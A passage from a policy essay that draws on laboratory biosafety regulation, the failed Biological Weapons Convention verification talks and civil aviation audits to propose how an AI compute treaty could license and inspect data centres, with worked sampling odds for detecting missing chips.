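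Officials told GAO that inspectors could easily see whether a door had a lock, but found it harder to judge whether scientists were working safely. Data centre inspectors would also be tempted to focus on chips and fences. A developer's statement that it has deleted a model, or trained a dangerous ability out of it, resembles Dugway's statement that its anthrax was dead. The regulator should ask for evidence that the developer's method works before accepting such a statement. The programme added similar requirements in January 2017, when new rules made laboratories validate their methods of killing pathogens.

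Counting vials wasn't a good defence against theft. Experts told GAO that a thief could take a tiny amount of a pathogen from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Similarly, a register of chips would not show that someone had copied a model.

Surprise visits would have helped inspectors see how a laboratory normally works, and an army general who discussed the Dugway investigation called for them. In February 2017 the programme decided that all its verification inspections (the visits between renewals) would be unannounced. But inspectors on a surprise visit would not have discovered that Dugway's supposedly dead anthrax was alive unless somebody had tested it.

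### Regulators with laboratories of their own

GAO found that the programme was not fully independent, because the CDC and the Agriculture Department both owned laboratories that the programme inspected. The two agencies agreed in 2012 that the Agriculture Department would lead inspections of CDC laboratories, and in 2015 that the CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories. After the 2015 agreement, the department's inspectors still led at least three inspections of its own laboratories. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the agreement.

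GAO made 11 recommendations, five of them about independence. It wanted a clear reporting line to senior management, procedures to make sure the agencies followed their agreement, and regular assessments of conflicts of interest. The programme has carried out all 11, according to GAO, and had an outside review of its structure in 2019, but it remains inside the two agencies. Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, does not oversee any laboratories that belong to its own agency.

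It is hard to tell whether the American programme has been lenient with government laboratories. Between 2003 and 2016 it suspended or revoked ten registrations, one of them federal. Federal laboratories made up 13% of registered laboratories in 2024, so one in ten is roughly what even-handed treatment would produce. A foreign government would have even less information to judge by.

### What a fixed list misses

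The American rules apply only to agents on the list. A laboratory can study West Nile virus under high containment without registering, because the virus is not a select agent. GAO contrasted this with Britain and Canada, whose regulators oversee all potentially hazardous pathogens. The table shows the three systems as GAO described them in 2017.

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
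| Pathogens covered | 66 listed agents and toxins | all potentially hazardous ones | thousands |
| Original reason for oversight | terrorism | accidents | accidents |
| Laboratories | 276 registered | 434 high-containment | 63 high-containment |
| Counting vials | a large part of inspections | not at every inspection | not at every inspection |

Canada adjusts its requirements to how dangerous the pathogen is. A licence for the most dangerous pathogens generally lasts one year, while others last three or five. Britain and Canada also apply extra security rules to a short list of pathogens that terrorists might want. They use the list to add duties, not to decide which laboratories need oversight.

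The American select agent programme leaves a gap because it requires laboratories to register only if they hold select agents. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious diseases. The CDC found no select agents there, so the owners had not needed to register.

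The list also changes slowly. The law requires officials to review it every two years. Federal Register (2024) sets out changes they proposed in January 2024, and the new list took effect almost a year later. Officials can act faster in an emergency, but even then they did not add combinations of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses until November 2021, nearly two years after Covid-19 appeared.

GAO did not recommend abandoning the list, which has advantages. A laboratory can easily tell whether the rules apply to it, and a court can tell whether the laboratory broke them. An AI licence will need definite limits for the same reasons. But if it covers only listed capabilities, training methods or amounts of computation, a developer can create a new danger without breaking its terms. Every large data centre should therefore have basic duties, such as keeping records and reporting unexpected dangerous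 abilities, with stricter duties for listed activities. The regulator should also be able to add an activity to the list immediately, as MIRI's draft allows for changes to thresholds.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Domestic licences would not have prevented this, because the government that would have issued them was running the programme.

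In 1995 negotiators in Geneva began drafting a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random, with about two weeks' notice, and could have investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the text even with changes. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed.

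Trade secrets were one of the main American objections. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of bacteria that makes a medicine efficiently, and a visitor who carried away a few cells could grow the strain elsewhere. Supporters replied that the host would control access during routine visits, and that American chemical companies already admitted foreign inspectors under managed access. The reply was reasonable, but biology is harder to protect than chemistry because the most valuable thing in the building can copy itself. A trained model is nearly as easy to copy, so inspectors at a data centre should never be able to take model parameters away.

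The United States also wanted to protect its biological defence work. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal, but a foreign inspector might have found that hard to judge. An outsider would have the same trouble telling whether a government AI project was studying dangerous models or building them.

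### The argument about false assurance

American officials also argued that the visits would catch few cheats and might make other governments feel safer than they were. A weapons programme needs little space and can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant. It can destroy its cultures before visitors arrive, or operate at an undeclared site.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret programme, and that inspections would find such a programme one time in ten. If inspectors find nothing, the chance falls only to

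0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If inspections would find a programme eight times in ten, a clean result would lower the chance that one exists to about 5%. The danger is that politicians treat a weak inspection like a strong one and stop looking. Iraq's clean nuclear inspections in the 1980s show that this danger is realistic.

Supporters of the protocol answered that nobody had promised certainty. They said visits would make cheating harder, since a government would have to hide or move its work, and more people would then learn about it. They also complained that the United States had pressed for weaker visits during the negotiations and then criticised the draft for being weak. Iraq's case supports their argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In 1995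 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. However, those inspectors had much wider powers than the protocol would have allowed.

The American criticism was a good reason to demand stronger inspections, but the United States did not propose any routine inspections. In November 2001 President George W. Bush called mainly for stricter national laws and better national oversight of laboratories, along with a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. This left other countries depending on each government's word about its own laboratories.

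### The talks in 2026

The members reopened the question in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Compliance and verification is one of its seven topics, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI, but he did not offer to admit foreign inspectors.

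The group was still revising its draft report in August 2026 (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). It had until December to finish. At a meeting in Geneva on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Even if the group agrees on a report, members will have to negotiate any inspections.

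### What a national licence proves to other countries

A foreign official who reads that the Select Agent Program suspended nobody in 2024 cannot tell whether the laboratories behaved well or the inspectors were lenient. Publishing more would help, but security limits how much detail the programme can release about who holds dangerous pathogens and where. An AI regulator would face the same limit with its register of data centres. Other governments would therefore need both the regulator's public reports and inspectors who can see confidential evidence.

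Data-centre inspectors would have to be precise about what they had established, to avoid giving false assurance. If they continuously monitored 40 large data centres for a month and detected no banned training run, they could reasonably report that none took place at those sites. The country might still have trained a dangerous model at a hidden site, so a useful report would state separately how likely the inspectors were to have found hidden sites of various sizes.

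Honest regulators can also be wrong. Some of Dugway's live anthrax went to laboratories in seven foreign countries while American officials believed it was dead. The recipients could have found out that it was alive only by testing it themselves.

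## Auditing national licensing authorities, as civil aviation does

Countries also have to trust one another's licences when airliners cross borders. An Ethiopian jet that lands in Washington flies under Ethiopian certificates, and American officials could not re-examine every foreign aircraft, pilot and mechanic. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets common standards and audits the national authorities that enforce them. ICAO stresses that it does not audit airlines directly. Under a data centre treaty on this model, international auditors would check the licensing authority in Tarn's country, and that authority would inspect Tarn.

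### What ICAO's auditors ask

ICAO's audits began in 1999 and had covered 187 states by the start of 2025. Those states oversee 99% of international air traffic. The auditors examine eight "critical elements" of each country's oversight. Five concern what a state has set up, such as laws and trained staff, and three concern what its officials then do. The table gives average scores for 159 states, taken from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

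| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| An authority with enough money and staff | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools for staff | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
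| Fixing safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Between 2022 and 2024 the auditors worked from 790 standard questions. They left out any that did not apply, such as questions about aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft. The score is

satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100%.

Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, and the government must submit a plan to correct it.

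States improved most at finding qualified staff and least at fixing known safety problems. A government can hire engineers without opposition, but grounding the national airline angers powerful people. Auditors of AI regulators should expect the same pattern and look most closely at the licences a regulator has refused or suspended. ICAO's overall score gives every question equal weight, so a state that failed 40 of the 790 questions would get 95%, even if those 40 mattered most. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate score for the questions that most affect safety.

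ControlAI's briefs would lose marks on the first element, because ICAO expects the law to give inspectors access to premises and records. The American export control office would score badly on staffing because it has so few officers abroad.

ICAO carried out only 36 full audits in the three years to the end of 2024, and at that rate each member would get one every 16 years. Between audits, states report through an online system, and ICAO sends smaller missions to check that they have fixed the problems found in earlier audits. Among states with at least two audits since ICAO introduced continuous monitoring, 50 raised their scores by an average of 21 points and 39 dropped by an average of 15. A good score from ten years ago is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is good today.

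ICAO partly credits the audits for the fall in fatal accidents since 1999. It compares the actual number with the number that would have occurred at the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. The actual number is lower, but ICAO acknowledges that aircraft technology improved over the same period, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the audits.

### When a regulator puts flights at risk

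If auditors find that a state lets a licence holder operate below minimum standards in a way that creates an immediate danger, ICAO calls this a significant safety concern. According to *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a presentation for national officials by Manjit Singh of ICAO, an ICAO committee has 15 days to confirm the concern, and the state then has 15 days to respond with evidence. If the response is inadequate, ICAO posts the concern on a restricted website for all its members. It tells the public if the problem remains unresolved after 90 days.

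Singh gives an example involving the published routes that pilots follow when they land by instruments. A foreign airline designed routes for an airport in 2013, noticed extra obstacles on a test flight, and strongly advised the national authority to survey them. The authority published the routes without a survey. ICAO recommended that the state suspend all its instrument approaches until it had checked them.

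According to ICAO (2025), nine significant safety concerns (SSCs) were unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO gives the details to other governments, which decide how to respond. It cannot ground aircraft itself. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reports that Thailand met only 21 of 100 criteria in an audit in January 2015. Japan and South Korea then blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines.

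ICAO also audits aviation security, but it shares those results only with governments, on a secure website, according to its *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. AI auditors could likewise publish whether a regulator can enforce a limit on training, but withhold the names of data centres that guard their models badly.

### How the United States downgrades other countries

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It uses ICAO's eight elements and puts each country in Category 1 if the country's oversight meets ICAO standards, or Category 2 if it does not.

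Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996. The FAA reassessed it in October 2018, discussed the results with Costa Rican officials in February 2019, and then moved the country to Category 2. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not start new ones.

The commercial effect was much larger when the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Delta had to stop selling seats under its own name on flights that its partner Aeromexico operated. Mexican airlines could not open new American routes, while American airlines could keep adding flights to Mexico. Mexico changed its aviation law and returned to Category 1 in September 2023. By April 2025 the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed both Mexico and Costa Rica in Category 1.

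Mexico's airlines lost business because of failings at their regulator, regardless of their own safety records. That is unfair to a careful airline, but it gives the whole industry a reason to press the government for a better regulator. Similarly, Tarn might lose foreign customers if its country's AI authority failed an audit, so it would have a strong reason to want that authority properly funded. However, American airlines gained from Mexico's downgrade, and a country that downgrades its competitors will always face suspicion about its motives, so an international body would be a more credible judge.

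### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities usually accept a new aircraft design after a limited review if the manufacturer's home authority has certified it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and authorities elsewhere largely relied on its work. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

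The FAA has long delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and just over 40 FAA officials oversaw them. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development without updating all the safety documents it had given the FAA. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently.

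In September 2020 the transportation committee of the House of Representatives published a harsher account. It reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported possible undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers.

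After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and most other major authorities acted before the FAA did.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about software that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA also has to check the assumptions behind a critical new feature before it can delegate that feature's approval.

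Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers because the agency could not do it all itself. In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks, even though a panel had blown out of a MAX in flight in 2024 because workers had left out four bolts.

### What an AI regulator could safely delegate

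An AI regulator would be in a weaker position than the FAA, which had decades of experience and a large engineering staff. It would have to rely on AI companies' knowledge, but it could choose which tasks to delegate to them. For example, Tarn's engineers could safely record chip deliveries, because an inspector can recount the chips. The regulator should itself assess a new training method or a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

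A developer could change an AI training run much as Boeing changed MCAS. Suppose the regulator approved Tarn's plan to train a chatbot, and Tarn later added weeks of training on computer hacking. The run might stay within its FLOP limit, but the original safety assessment would no longer apply. Tarn should have to apply for an amendment before adding the hacking training, as American pathogen laboratories do before starting a new line of research.

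Employees who check work on the regulator's behalf also need protection from their managers. They should be able to speak to officials privately, and Tarn should not be able to dismiss them without the regulator's agreement. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators avoids part of the problem by using people from outside the company, but they would still depend on the company's staff to explain the systems.

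ICAO considers a state responsible for oversight even when it delegates the work, and its audit questions cover how the authority supervises people who act for it. Auditors can ask whether the authority has a procedure for this supervision, but they would be much less likely to notice that one company had quietly changed one piece of software.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues (2023) base their plan for certifying whole states partly on aviation. An International AI Organization would certify states and leave national regulators to oversee companies. States would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs. The organisation could require states to adopt both restrictions in order to be certified.

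Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal under which companies would need a national licence to train AI models above a compute threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest setting that threshold at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal's emphasis on trade draws on a study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

The import ban would be difficult to apply. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips, but cannot tell whether a car's designer used an uncertified model. Because so many companies now use AI, a literal ban could cover most of a country's exports. A ban on AI models and cloud services would be narrower and easier to enforce, except against models whose parameters are public.

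### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold only if they accepted three kinds of audit. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would set and revise the threshold. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China as members.

Public bodies would audit the models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits. Governance auditors would read a company's emergency procedures and interview its staff to find out whether they take safety seriously, as IAEA teams do at nuclear plants.

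The institutes could also ask a developer to prove that risks stay below a stated level. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. The treaty could not apply such a requirement to AI models until the science improves.

An institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth, because the work requires security clearances. Other members would have to accept its results, as aviation authorities accepted the FAA's certificate for the MAX. The treaty should therefore let a foreign institute ask for the underlying evidence and repeat some tests. Members would also need the right to bar a model at home while they waited for an answer, as China did with the MAX. Scholefield and colleagues add that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but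 they leave enforcement to governments.

### Belfield's agency and the Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield combines audits of countries with checks on data centres, and ties both to the supply of chips. An International AI Agency would develop in five phases:

1. National safety institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes share information and agree on methods.
3. Governments turn the methods into common standards at AI summits.
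4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, partly by remote means that do not reveal what a company is computing.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Belfield puts inspections last because governments resist them, and notes that the IAEA did not agree its model terms for inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Data-centre inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Leaving inspections until last makes it easier for states to join, but they would have to rely on one another's regulators when mistrust is greatest. Trial inspections like those in the chemical industry could begin much earlier.

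The Secure Chips Agreement would penalise states by barring them from importing large numbers of the latest AI chips unless the agency had certified their rules for advanced AI. A state that lost access could regain it by complying. Members would first build a registry of chips, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then audit suppliers at random and require security features in new chips.

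Belfield expects the threat to work because chips become outdated quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent a division between approved and unapproved states. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could harmonise rules among friendly countries, but it would not assure the United States and China about each other's data centres.

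### Fewer inspectors and more trust

Auditing regulators takes far fewer people than inspecting every site. ICAO has a roster of 114 qualified auditors and experts for the whole world, and member states lend many of them. If 40 countries had large data centres, an AI body working at ICAO's pace of 12 full audits a year could reach each country about every three years. It would also need fewer of the engineers whom AI companies pay well.

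Governments also find these audits easier to accept. ICAO audited both the United States and China in 2024, which suggests both can tolerate foreigners examining a civilian regulator. But states asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's security audits between 2022 and 2024, often at short notice. ICAO's manual now provides for escalation, which can end in a significant safety concern if a state keeps putting off a safety audit. An AI treaty should have such a rule from the start.

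The model's main weakness is that it tests a regulator's competence more than its honesty. A government could have good laws, skilled staff and tidy files, and still let a favoured company break the limits. Auditors could guard against this by choosing some licensed sites at random and watching the national inspectors at work there. Suppose a country has 100 licensed data centres, ten of them are breaking their terms, and a visit always reveals a violation. Visiting ten sites at random would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one violator. If the government were protecting a secret project at just one of these sites, the chance would be one in ten.

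That difference matters more for AI than for aviation. A lax aviation authority tends to leave many small faults across many airlines, so auditors who check a sample will probably find some. But a treaty against dangerous AI could fail because of one training run at one site. ICAO's timetable would also be too slow. Its committee and the accused state can take 30 days before other members see a concern. In that time, a site the size of Colossus 2 could pass ControlAI's training threshold about 70 times.

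Russia shows how a large country can put up with trade penalties. After Western sanctions in 2022, it let its airlines keep flying hundreds of leased foreign jets, even though the authorities that first registered the jets had suspended their safety certificates. ICAO declared a significant safety concern that year, which was still unresolved at the end of 2024. Russian airlines lost many foreign routes but kept their domestic passengers.

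China could also keep training models for its own market on its own chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a Chinese supply chain for advanced chips was years if not decades away, but a treaty might have to last longer than that. The United States would be even harder to punish. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in making its chips, but the Asian suppliers rely on American military protection and would be very unlikely to cut it off over a failed audit. The threat of losing a certificate would therefore be weakest against the two countries where a violation would matter most.

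## Checking the site, the chips and the records of a licensed data centre

Auditors who look only at the regulator could miss a single secret training run, so inspectors would also have to go into the data centres. Suppose Tarn has grown and applies for a licence for a new site with 100,000 H100 chips in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. That many chips would draw about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). At 40% of top speed, they would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

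No treaty inspector has yet checked an AI data centre, but inspectors in other fields already take most of the necessary steps. The steps in the table would establish whether the right chips are at the site. Determining what the chips have computed is a separate and harder task.

| Step | What inspectors would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Building plans | compare the finished building with its drawings | existing practice at nuclear plants, proposed for data centres |
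| Inventory | match serial numbers with a register | existing practice in American export checks |
| Seals and cameras | look for opened servers and moved chips | existing practice at nuclear sites, proposed for data centres |
| Power and cooling | compare meter readings with the declared chips | only proposed, though operators already keep the readings |
| Location signals | time the chips' replies to nearby computers | tested on H100s |
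| Deliveries, repairs and scrap | check what enters and leaves | practised at a missile factory until 2009, proposed for data centres |
| Return requests | have the operator hand in randomly chosen chips | only proposed |
| Staff interviews | question technicians about the records | existing practice in nuclear and chemical inspections, proposed for data centres |
| Report | list what the team checked and what did not match | existing practice in nuclear, chemical and export checks |

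### From the drawings to the building

Tarn's application would include drawings of the halls, doors, loading bays, power lines, cooling pipes and network cables. Once the building is finished, inspectors would walk through it with the drawings and take measurements, as IAEA inspectors do at a nuclear plant. If the outer walls are 20 metres longer than the rooms inside account for, there may be a hidden hall.

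The electrical equipment is probably a better guide than the floor space. A substation that can supply 260 megawatts to a site that needs 130 might be meant for a later expansion, but Tarn should have to say so in its application. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests a similar calculation for chip factories, where the floor area and the number of chip-printing machines limit how many chips a factory could have made.

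Inspectors would have to come back whenever Tarn rebuilt a hall. That could be every few years, because new generations of chips often need different racks and cooling.

### A register of 100,000 chips

If inspectors counted the chips after the site opened, five pairs would need 52 working days to check all 12,500 servers. This assumes that each pair takes ten minutes to open a server and read its eight serial numbers. It would be easier for inspectors to register the chips as they arrive, since delivery takes months anyway, and to compare each delivery with the manufacturer's sales records. Some operators already do similar paperwork, because data centres in the American Validated End User programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

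Inspectors can't rely on serial numbers alone, because they are easy to fake. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and secretly sent huge numbers of them to China. To get through an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled the company's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, they allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of these replicas. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

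AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of the three, a contractor for the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October. The company was not a defendant.

Tarn's inspectors should therefore switch on the servers they check. An H100 contains a secret cryptographic key, which it can use to sign a random number that the inspector supplies. A replica could not produce the signature. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from the most capable governments. Anyone who extracted a key could use it to produce the chip's signatures on another machine, so inspectors would need to see the chip as well as check its signature.

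### Seals, cameras and meters

After the baseline inventory, inspectors would seal the servers and install cameras. Scher and colleagues point to the IAEA, which has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. Technicians would often have to break a server's seal to replace failed parts, so each broken seal would need a matching entry in the repair log.

Data centres already have security cameras, but a foreign government would want some that Tarn doesn't control. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own and aim them at the chips. The cameras could also show whether anyone had changed the cables between servers. In the replica case, surveillance cameras filmed the conspirators relabelling the servers, which suggests that installing cameras would be worthwhile.

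An operator might replace the live camera feed with an AI-generated one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several defences. Each camera would sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware and be in view of another camera. Laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors have used alongside cameras, could detect movement independently. During a remote inspection, the inspector could ask a technician to hold up a code or open a particular rack. The cameras the IAEA uses are not sold on the open market, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial alternative they found records its own time and location.

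Power meters can reveal unregistered chips. If Tarn secretly added 1,000 H100s, they would use about 1.3 megawatts, or 1% of the site's normal demand. Sixteen extra chips would use about 20 kilowatts, too little to distinguish from normal changes in the load. Scher and Thiergart add that comparing power use with the number of chips is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

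Tarn could try to bypass the electricity meter with a hidden cable, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and removing 130 megawatts with water that warms by 10°C takes about 3.1 tonnes of water a second. Inspectors could measure the water's flow and temperature themselves and compare the heat with the metered electricity. This comparison works less well for detecting missing chips, because if Tarn had removed 1,000 chips, it could run electric heaters in their place and both sets of readings would look normal.

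### Chips that leave the building

Repairs give an operator a regular excuse to remove chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, Tarn would replace 450 chips a year, more than one a day. Inspectors could not attend every repair, but Tarn could keep the failed chips in a sealed cage until the next visit. A team that came every three months would find about 110 of them, check them against the repair log, and watch them being destroyed, as MIRI's draft requires.

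Timing messages to the chips in use could also show roughly where they are. A trusted computer at a known place sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the network of trusted computers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check for exported AI chips.

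Location checks suit export controls better than a treaty. They could show that a chip had probably not gone from Malaysia to China, but not whether Tarn had moved it to a warehouse across the street. They also don't work while a chip is packed in a box. An owner can delay a chip's replies to hide its position, and a fast private line could make a distant chip seem nearer if the checker assumed ordinary internet speeds.

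Avellar and Grunewald also propose a random return request, which would work at any distance. The authority would pick a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or trade office, where staff would examine them and send them back. A treaty body could use its own regional offices. The owner would lose little computing time, and the authority would need far fewer trips, but the staff would have to be good at recognising relabelled chips.

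### The first surprise visit

Ten inspectors arrive at Tarn's gate three months after the site opened. They check their escorts' identities against a list that Tarn supplied in advance, a precaution Avellar and Grunewald propose against impostors like the one from the law firm. Two inspectors watch the exits. Tarn hands over its current register before the inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random, so that it can't adjust the register to suit the draw.

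If 1% of the chips are missing, the chance that all 300 are nevertheless in place is about

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

The team therefore has a 95% chance of discovering the loss. Detecting smaller losses requires much larger samples. The table again assumes that five pairs each take ten minutes per server and that everyone is free to count. Its last column uses Scher and colleagues' training times.

| Chips missing | Random sample for a 95% chance | Servers to open | Time needed | Missing chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in |
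|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 29 | 1 hour | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 10 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 2,950 | 2,700 | 11 working days | 4 months |
| 16 | 17,000 | 9,700 | 40 working days | 2 years |

The inspectors must draw the chips individually, because Tarn would probably have removed whole servers. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would be quicker and would also cover about 300 chips, but it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the loss. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every replica. If they recognised only half, the chance of detecting a 1% loss would drop to 78%, and they would need to sample about 600 chips to restore it to 95%.

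Sixteen chips would take two years to reach MIRI's limit, but an operator that took 16 from each of 60 sites would have almost 1,000. Inspectors can't realistically find losses that small by sampling. They can find them with seals and a complete register, because anyone who removes 16 chips has to open at least two sealed servers, and inspectors could check every server opened since the last visit. If technicians had opened about 110 servers to replace chips, this would take the team half a day, instead of 40 days for the random sample. Checking servers opened for other repairs would add to that time.

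Some inspectors would meanwhile interview technicians one at a time, without managers present. They might ask a technician how many chips she replaced last month and compare her answer with the log. Baker and colleagues like interviews because interviews need little preparation or new technology, but say their effectiveness depends on how well any accomplices can lie. They also mention the possibility of improved lie detection and warn that governments could abuse it.

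The report would list the serial numbers the team checked, any discrepancies, Tarn's explanations and what Tarn must correct. Avellar and Grunewald would attach photographs with the time and place recorded. The report should also give the odds that the sample would reveal missing chips. The sample of 300 chips had a 95% chance of revealing a loss of 1,000 chips but only about a 5% chance of revealing a loss of 16.

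### What inspectors should not learn

The AI model is the most valuable thing in the building, and an inspector could carry a copy out in a pocket. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Inspectors should therefore bring no phones or storage devices and never connect their own equipment to Tarn's network. They could read the chips' signatures with a simple device that shows only whether each signature is valid.

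Tarn would also have reason to distrust the inspectors' equipment, since a camera or reader might contain a hidden transmitter. The inspectors could bring several identical devices and let Tarn take some apart. The photographs could stay in a jointly sealed cabinet on the site.

Checking a server would also interrupt its work. Stopping one server can halt a training run that uses thousands of others, so Tarn would need a few minutes to move the work to spare machines. It could then shut the server down, clear its memory so that no customer's data remained, and switch it back on for the signature test. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes memory wiping, physical monitoring and air-gapping (cutting off from outside networks) for the equipment that would check computing records.

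Operators can easily cover customers' names under the managed access rules that chemical plants use, but power readings are harder to make harmless. Minute-by-minute figures might show when a customer starts and stops training, while daily averages would hide this along with much of what inspectors are looking for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that each extra measure of assurance can expose something of strategic value, and that better AI analysis makes the problem worse because the tools that detect violations can also infer secrets from the evidence. A photograph of some racks and a month of power readings might each be harmless alone, but together let a rival estimate the size of a customer's next model. A treaty would therefore need to limit what data inspectors collect, how long they keep it and which data they combine.

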